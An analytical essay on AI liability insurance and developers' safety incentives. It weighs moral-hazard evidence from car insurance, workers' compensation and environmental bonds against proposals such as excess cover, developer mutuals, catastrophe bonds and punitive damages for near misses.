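Car insurance provides evidence that moral hazard can cause deaths. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia (2004) studied traffic deaths in US states between 1970 and 1998, when many states made insurance compulsory. They used changes in the law to separate the effect of insurance from other differences between states, and concluded that wider insurance coverage led to more deaths. They also estimated that no-fault laws, which limit lawsuits against drivers who cause accidents, increased deaths by about 6%.

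No-fault laws reduce the driver's liability itself, so the 6% is not an estimate of the effect of insurance. The finding about insurance depends on the assumption that compulsory insurance laws affected deaths only by getting more drivers insured. If states passed these laws alongside other changes to road safety, the estimate of insurance's effect could be too high or too low.

Even so, the result is a reason for caution about expecting insurers to make AI developers safer. Drivers may be killed in a crash, a danger developers don't face, and premiums usually rise after an accident. Yet insurance still seems to have made some drivers less careful.

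Early estimates of moral hazard in workers' compensation may have been too high. Hunt and Dillender report a 1990 study in which a 10% rise in benefits increased the number of people receiving them by about 7%, which might mean that better-insured workers took more risks. A 2012 study with 25 years of data found an increase of less than 1%. Two studies also found that deaths at work fell when benefits rose, probably because employers had more to lose. Some of the extra claims in the early research may have been for injuries that workers would not have reported when benefits were lower.

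### How far the evidence applies to AI developers

In the fuel tank and Texas oil studies, harm was greatest when someone else paid for accidents and nobody charged firms for the risk. Station owners could rely on a state fund, and small drillers could escape the bill through bankruptcy. Harm fell when an outsider with money at stake began charging firms according to their risk. The workers' compensation research suggests that harm also falls when firms bear more of their own losses, though concealment explains part of the apparent improvement.

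None of these studies compares accidents at a firm that can pay for all the harm it causes with accidents at the same firm after it has bought well-priced insurance. That comparison, between cases (a) and (c) in the earlier example, is the one that matters for a developer as rich as Google or Anthropic. The Californian research on injured workers comes closest, but it did not measure prevention. BP's two disasters are also relevant, but BP is only one company.

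There are also so few AI developers that researchers may never be able to measure directly how insurance affects them. Michigan had more than 1,500 leaks a year before its reform, so a fall of 20% was easy to see. If ten AI developers each had a 1% yearly risk of a catastrophic accident, we would expect two accidents over 20 years. If insurance halved that risk, we would expect one, and the difference could easily be luck.

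Fuel tanks were also easier to insure than AI, because insurers knew that old bare steel corrodes and could ask how old a tank was. AI insurers have no equally simple measure of risk.

The bond requirement had little effect on the largest fifth of Texas producers, which included firms with yearly revenue of little more than $1 million. Every leading AI developer is far bigger than that, but it could still cause more harm than it can pay for, as a small driller can. A driller with $100,000 that might leave a $1 million clean-up can lose only a tenth of the cost, which is about the share that Anthropic could lose in a catastrophe as costly as the coronavirus pandemic.

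| Evidence | What it suggests | How well it applies to large AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths at work and self-insurance | Bearing losses may make firms safer | Poorly: accidents are common, and the comparison is between states |
| Experience rating | Bearing losses encourages both safety and concealment | Fairly well on concealment, less well on rare accidents |
| Michigan fuel tanks | Priced insurance is better than nearly free cover | Poorly, except for harm a developer could not pay for |
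| Texas drilling bonds | Outside guarantees restrain firms that could escape through bankruptcy | Well for small start-ups and the very largest harms, poorly for losses a rich developer can afford |
| Coal self-bonds | A large company's promise can fail when its industry does | Fairly well on ability to pay, but no evidence about care |
| Car insurance | Insurance can increase harm | Poorly: millions of individuals, with their own lives at risk |

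Diseases that develop slowly may be a better guide to some AI risks than sudden injuries. Hunt and Dillender report that even self-insured employers, which pay every claim directly, have too many workers disabled by such diseases. Workers often retire or change jobs before they fall ill, so the employer that exposed them may never pay for the harm. An AI developer has the same weak incentive to prevent harm that appears years after it releases a model. Hunt and Dillender conclude that financial incentives cannot replace direct regulation of workplace health and safety.

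## Arrangements that combine a developer's own losses with outside scrutiny

A developer can bear some of its own losses and still have an outsider check its work if it pays the first part of every loss itself and insures the rest. Weil wants the law to require a similar arrangement, in which AI developers must buy liability insurance but still bear part of each loss. How careful this makes a developer depends a good deal on how much it must pay before the insurer starts paying.

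### Cover that starts where the developer's assets end

The most a developer can lose is everything it has. Friedman's plan for rival developers to share losses uses this limit. The rivals would pay only after the developer that caused the accident had run out of money, so that developer's assets would work like a deductible. An insurer could sell cover on the same terms.

The developer in case (d) has $4 billion to lose and could cause $10 billion of harm. It keeps the first $4 billion of any loss and buys $6 billion of excess cover. Its insurer is only moderately well informed, and lowers the premium by half of what the developer's care saves the insurer. The $30 million precaution cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, which saves the developer an average of $20 million a year on its own losses. It also saves the insurer an average of $30 million, so the developer's premium falls by $15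 million. The developer saves $35 million in total, which is more than the precaution costs, so it takes the precaution.

| Arrangement | Yearly saving on own losses | Yearly saving in premium | Total | Takes the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $20 million | Nothing | $20 million | No |
| Insures the whole $10 billion | Nothing | $25 million | $25 million | No |
| Keeps $1 billion, insures $9 billion | $5 million | $22.5 million | $27.5 million | No |
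| Keeps $4 billion, insures $6 billion | $20 million | $15 million | $35 million | Yes |

More generally, suppose the developer keeps an amount R of a loss h, and the insurer passes on a share s of its saving. A precaution that lowers the probability of an accident by d is worth d[R + s(h − R)] to the developer. When the developer keeps $4 billion of the loss, the insurer has to pass on a little more than a third of its saving, compared with 60% under full cover. The test that was right 80% of the time in the earlier example was too inaccurate to make full insurance work, but it would be just accurate enough here.

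Excess cover also gives the developer a reason to limit the damage from an accident. An uninsured developer with $4 billion would save nothing from a shutdown system that halved the harm to $5 billion, because the accident would still bankrupt it. With the excess policy, the system would cut the insurer's payout from $6 billion to $1 billion. That would save the insurer $50 million a year on average and lower the developer's premium by $25 million.

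The policy memo *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* recommends that developers also pay coinsurance, a share of perhaps 10% to 20% of losses above their retention. A developer whose retention used up all its money couldn't pay this share, so it would need a smaller retention. For example, it could pay the first $3 billion of losses and a seventh of the next $7 billion. It would still have $4 billion at stake, but the shutdown system would now save it about $29 million a year. The memo also recommends suspending coinsurance for the first two or three days after a developer detects a problem, so that cost does not delay an emergency response.

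This design leaves a gap if the developer's assets shrink. If the developer has $4 billion when it buys the policy and $1 billion a year later, nobody will pay for losses between those two amounts. The memo suggests collateral, such as money in escrow or a guarantee from a parent company. Alternatively, the policy could start paying wherever the developer's money ran out, but the insurer would then have to watch the developer's finances as closely as its models.

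As with full cover, the developer would not buy this policy voluntarily, because it pays only for losses that would otherwise fall on victims. A law requiring the policy would raise the developer's yearly costs to at least $80 million, so it would also close the business that earned $60 million a year and caused more than that in harm.

The design has no effect on the richest developers. Commercial insurers could cover only about $20 billion, and Anthropic is worth far more than that, so they couldn't offer it a policy that starts above its assets. An outsider will have a stake in Anthropic's accidents only if the cover starts much lower.

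Insurance also depends on developers being liable for harm. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, criticized a suggestion that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they create. They argue that if courts do not hold developers liable, premiums will stop tracking the risk, even where the law requires insurance. If victims could collect in only half of cases, the $35 million saving in the example would fall to $17.5 million, and the developer would again refuse the precaution.

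### Requiring assets or requiring insurance

A government could instead ban any developer whose assets are below a set minimum. A minimum of $10 billion would make every remaining developer take the precaution, and no insurer would have to know anything about AI. Any minimum above $6 billion would be enough for this precaution.

An asset rule would also exclude useful companies. Suppose a developer with $4 billion runs a business that earns $90 million a year before accident costs. With the precaution, the business costs society $80 million a year, so it is worth running, but an asset rule would close it. A well-informed insurer would charge $50 million for full cover, which would leave the developer a profit of $10 million after it paid $30 million for the precaution.

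Shavell finds that compulsory insurance tends to dilute the incentive to take precautions when insurers can't observe them. This applies most clearly to a rich developer, which would take precautions if it were uninsured but would have no reason to if the law made it buy full cover at a flat premium. An asset rule is therefore better where insurers are poorly informed and few worthwhile developers are poor, while compulsory insurance is better where insurers can tell who is careful and small developers could contribute a lot.

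The choice also depends on what counts as an asset. A rule that counted data centres or the value of a company's shares would cost a rich developer nothing, but an accident might destroy much of that value. The American coal companies that passed similar tests went bankrupt around the same time. Money set aside in safe bonds would protect victims better, but if $10 billion earned five percentage points a year less in bonds than it would in the business, the rule would cost the developer $500 million a year, five times the expected harm from a careless developer in the example.

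Trout objects to minimum assets for the same reason that he objects to pure captives, which is that neither brings in an outsider.

### Trout's narrow mandate

Trout thinks a badly designed insurance requirement would achieve little. He gives the example of a law that requires a wide range of AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm, lets insurers exclude catastrophes and accepts any insurer. Several insurers would probably compete for this business and wait to learn about the risk from claims. The largest developers would use their captive insurers.

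His preferred mandate would apply only to the few frontier developers, and only to named catastrophic risks. Each developer would need about $2 billion or more of cover. The policy could not exclude the failure of critical infrastructure, harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or systemic harm from the widespread use of AI agents. Pure captives would not qualify, and the insurer would need a high financial strength rating, such as an A from AM Best.

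The price of a $2 billion policy would give the developer with $4 billion little extra reason to take the precaution. If the policy covered losses above the developer's assets and the insurer passed on half of what the precaution saved it, the precaution would be worth $25 million a year to the developer, which is less than it costs. The developer would need more than $4 billion of cover before the precaution paid for itself. An insurer offering $2 billion would therefore have to make the precaution a condition of cover.

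A rich developer would lose little of its incentive under the mandate, even if the insurer noticed nothing. It would still bear $8 billion of a $10 billion accident, so it would still gain $40 million a year from the precaution. The mandate therefore carries little risk of moral hazard for very large accidents, and any benefit would come mainly from the insurer's inspections and conditions. The risk is greater for accidents costing less than $2 billion, because the policy could cover the whole loss unless it included a retention.

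Insurers have mentioned premiums of 6% to 10% of the limit to Trout for smaller catastrophe policies. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. The major developers could afford that, but it would be at least four times the annual revenue of a company like Mistral, which made about $30 million a year when Trout collected his figures. Trout suggests that if the mandate reached smaller developers, the amount of cover could rise with their activity.

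A more serious danger is that nobody would sell the cover. Based on his conversations with insurers, Trout expects that a few might offer several hundred million dollars, but that the market would probably fail much above $500 million. Zeballos-Roig reported that Anthropic has also warned about insurers' limited capacity. Trout says that halting AI development for lack of insurance would be a pyrrhic victory. Weil is less worried about developers having to slow down because they can't afford their premiums, which he regards as the system working. He is right if the premium reflects the danger. But an insurer that refuses to sell at any price may not understand AI, and its refusal would stop careful and careless developers alike.

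Trout proposes that governments encourage developers to form a mutual, as nuclear operators did with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. If the developers failed to agree, governments could force insurers to cover the risk together through a joint underwriting association. Trout expects an association to charge more than a mutual and to put less effort into preventing losses. Either one would probably have a monopoly, which he sees as an advantage because rivals could not undercut its safety work.

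*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI. Investors would put cash into a separate legal entity, and the developer would pay them every year for taking the risk. If a defined AI catastrophe happened, the cash would go towards the damages. The developer's payments would rise or fall with an independent index of its safety, so the bond would encourage the developer to be careful only to the extent that the index was accurate.

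Reti and Weil estimate that developers would each year pay 10% to 14% of the amount covered. At that rate, five developers paying $10 million each could support $350 million to $500 million of cover in total, or at most $100 million per developer. Reti and Weil think regulation and growing confidence could expand the market to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. That is at most half of the $10 billion needed to provide Trout's $2 billion for each of the five.

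GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* is more hopeful about ordinary insurance for AI agents, and concludes that policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates. It too predicts that insuring catastrophes will require special arrangements, such as a mutual, catastrophe bonds or government support.

In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes combining compulsory private insurance with an industry pool for smaller, recurring losses and federal reinsurance for the largest. The federal reinsurance addresses the shortage of private cover. The pool is harder to justify, because large developers can afford recurring losses, and sharing those losses with rivals would weaken each developer's incentive to prevent them.

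### Making developers pay for one another's accidents

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, September 2026) proposes a mutual for frontier developers that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool money for safety research. It argues that courts are too slow and poorly equipped to do this work, and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers without an expert investigation.

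Suppose that five developers each have a 1% yearly risk of causing $10 billion of harm, and that a mutual splits every loss equally among them. If one developer takes the $30 million precaution, the group's expected losses fall by $50 million a year, but that developer's share falls by only $10 million, so no developer would take the precaution alone. If all five take it, each developer's share falls by $50 million, and all five should vote for a rule that requires it. Each would still save money by breaking the rule, so the mutual would have to inspect its members and penalize those that cheated.

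Trout reports that scholars agree mutuals tend to create less moral hazard than insurers owned by outside investors, and that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers making an industry safer involve mutuals. Members understand the risk and share the gains from reducing it. America's oldest mutual, founded in Philadelphia in 1752, encouraged people to build in brick and helped improve firefighting equipment, according to Trout and colleagues. But its members were protecting their own houses, while much of the harm from AI would fall on strangers. Members of an AI mutual would therefore care about that harm mainly to the extent that courts made them pay for it.

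Friedman's plan, shared residual liability, keeps more of the loss with the developer that caused it. Rivals would pay only for damages above what that developer could afford. If the developer with $4 billion caused $10 billion of harm, four rivals would share the remaining $6 billion. The precaution would save the developer $20 million a year and its rivals $30 million between them. It would still cost the developer $10 million a year more than it saved, but the rivals would gain enough to pay the difference or to put a lot of pressure on the developer to take the precaution.

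The Price-Anderson Act already imposes a similar rule on American nuclear operators, requiring the operators of every licensed reactor to contribute after an accident at one. Friedman would set each AI developer's share by its riskiness, using measures such as computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These mostly measure how much a developer does, so a developer that tested its models more thoroughly would not pay a smaller share.

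Developers that share losses might protect one another from liability instead of pushing for better safety. Trout points out that under a negligence rule, courts often compare a company's conduct with normal practice in its industry, so a monopoly insurer could keep its members' liability low by keeping that standard low. If the insurer paid for research that produced a much better safeguard, members that didn't adopt it might become negligent. Trout therefore expects such an insurer to bring the worst members up to the industry's standard, but not necessarily to raise the standard itself. Strict liability would largely remove this problem, because members would pay for their accidents whatever the rest of the industry did.

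A developer may not want competitors' engineers to examine an unreleased model, and the competitors might exaggerate a safety problem to delay the model's launch. Friedman thinks genuine cooperation on safety would probably survive a challenge under competition law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt.

Rivals may also be unable to pay when victims need them to. A disaster that turned the public against AI could reduce the value of every developer at once. Even without such a fall, five developers worth $2 trillion each could not cover a catastrophe as costly as the coronavirus pandemic.

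### Charging developers for near misses

Weil also proposes punitive damages for near misses as a way to address harms that nobody could pay for. In the AXRP interview *28 - Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he explained that a court would add these to ordinary damages for the actual harm. To set the amount, it would estimate how likely a catastrophe should have seemed to the developer when it trained and released the system, then multiply that probability by the size of the catastrophe.

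In Weil's example, a system could kill a million people, with a probability of 0.01%, or wipe out humanity, with a probability of 0.0001%. The expected number of deaths is 100 from the first risk and about 8,000 from the second, counting only people alive today. At $10 million per life, roughly the figure that American regulators use, the expected harm from both risks together is $81 billion. Weil notes that courts tend to use somewhat lower values.

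The damages also have to account for the risky releases that never lead to a near miss. Suppose a release has a one in 10,000 chance of causing $16 trillion of harm, for an expected harm of $1.6 billion. If half of these releases led to a smaller accident and a lawsuit, damages of $3.2 billion in each case would make the developer bear the whole risk on average. If only one in ten did, the damages would have to be $16 billion, and if one in 100 did, $160 billion. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil accepts that his method will not work for catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning.

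Weil would apply these damages only to harms too large to insure. He understood in 2024 that the largest policies covered around $10 billion, so courts might start with a threshold near that level. If a developer bought a $100 billion policy, courts could raise the threshold to that amount. This would give developers a reason to seek outside cover they would otherwise avoid.

American law would have to change first. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Constitution limits how far punitive damages can exceed compensatory damages. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, an award of $16 billion would be 1,600 times that amount. Juries would also have to choose between experts who disagree widely about the chance of a catastrophe. Weil thinks the juries' errors would matter little as long as they were not biased in one direction, because a developer responds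 to the damages it expects on average.

Concealment may be a bigger problem. A developer that could owe billions of dollars for a small accident has a strong reason to hide it, so the scheme would need strict rules on reporting incidents.

### What legislators and developers have said

The main legislative proposals that Weil reviewed in July 2026 rely on private auditors instead of insurers. He thinks Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act to require insurance, since the bill already provides for licensed auditors and federal oversight. Virginia has told a state commission to study using such auditors. In Connecticut's pilot scheme, an auditor's certificate would help a developer in court but would not fully protect it from liability.

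California's SB 813, which failed in the 2026 session, would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met the standards of an accredited private organization. Such a shield would remove most of the benefit of excess cover, because a developer that could not be sued would save nothing on its own losses or its premium by taking extra precautions. It would have a financial reason to take only the precautions needed to qualify for the shield.

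Weil reports that some AI companies are buying cover for AI agents and helping to develop safety standards linked to insurance. He adds that some developers are open to well-designed government requirements, but does not name any developer that supports compulsory insurance.

Anthropic has publicly asked for more direct government control. By mid-October 2026 it had presented a draft AI safety and security bill to US lawmakers, according to *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026). Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the draft left out some of what the company wanted to become law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought the terms were too weak a starting point. Later that month, *Anthropic Tells California Governor Courts Should Be Able to Block Risky AI Models* (Rozen, 2026) reported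 that the company wanted officials to be able to seek court orders against the release of dangerous models. By the end of November it had delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI, according to *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026).

A court order can stop a release regardless of how much the developer has to lose. But officials would have to recognize the danger in time and persuade a judge. A developer that bears its own losses has a reason to act even on dangers that only its staff know about.
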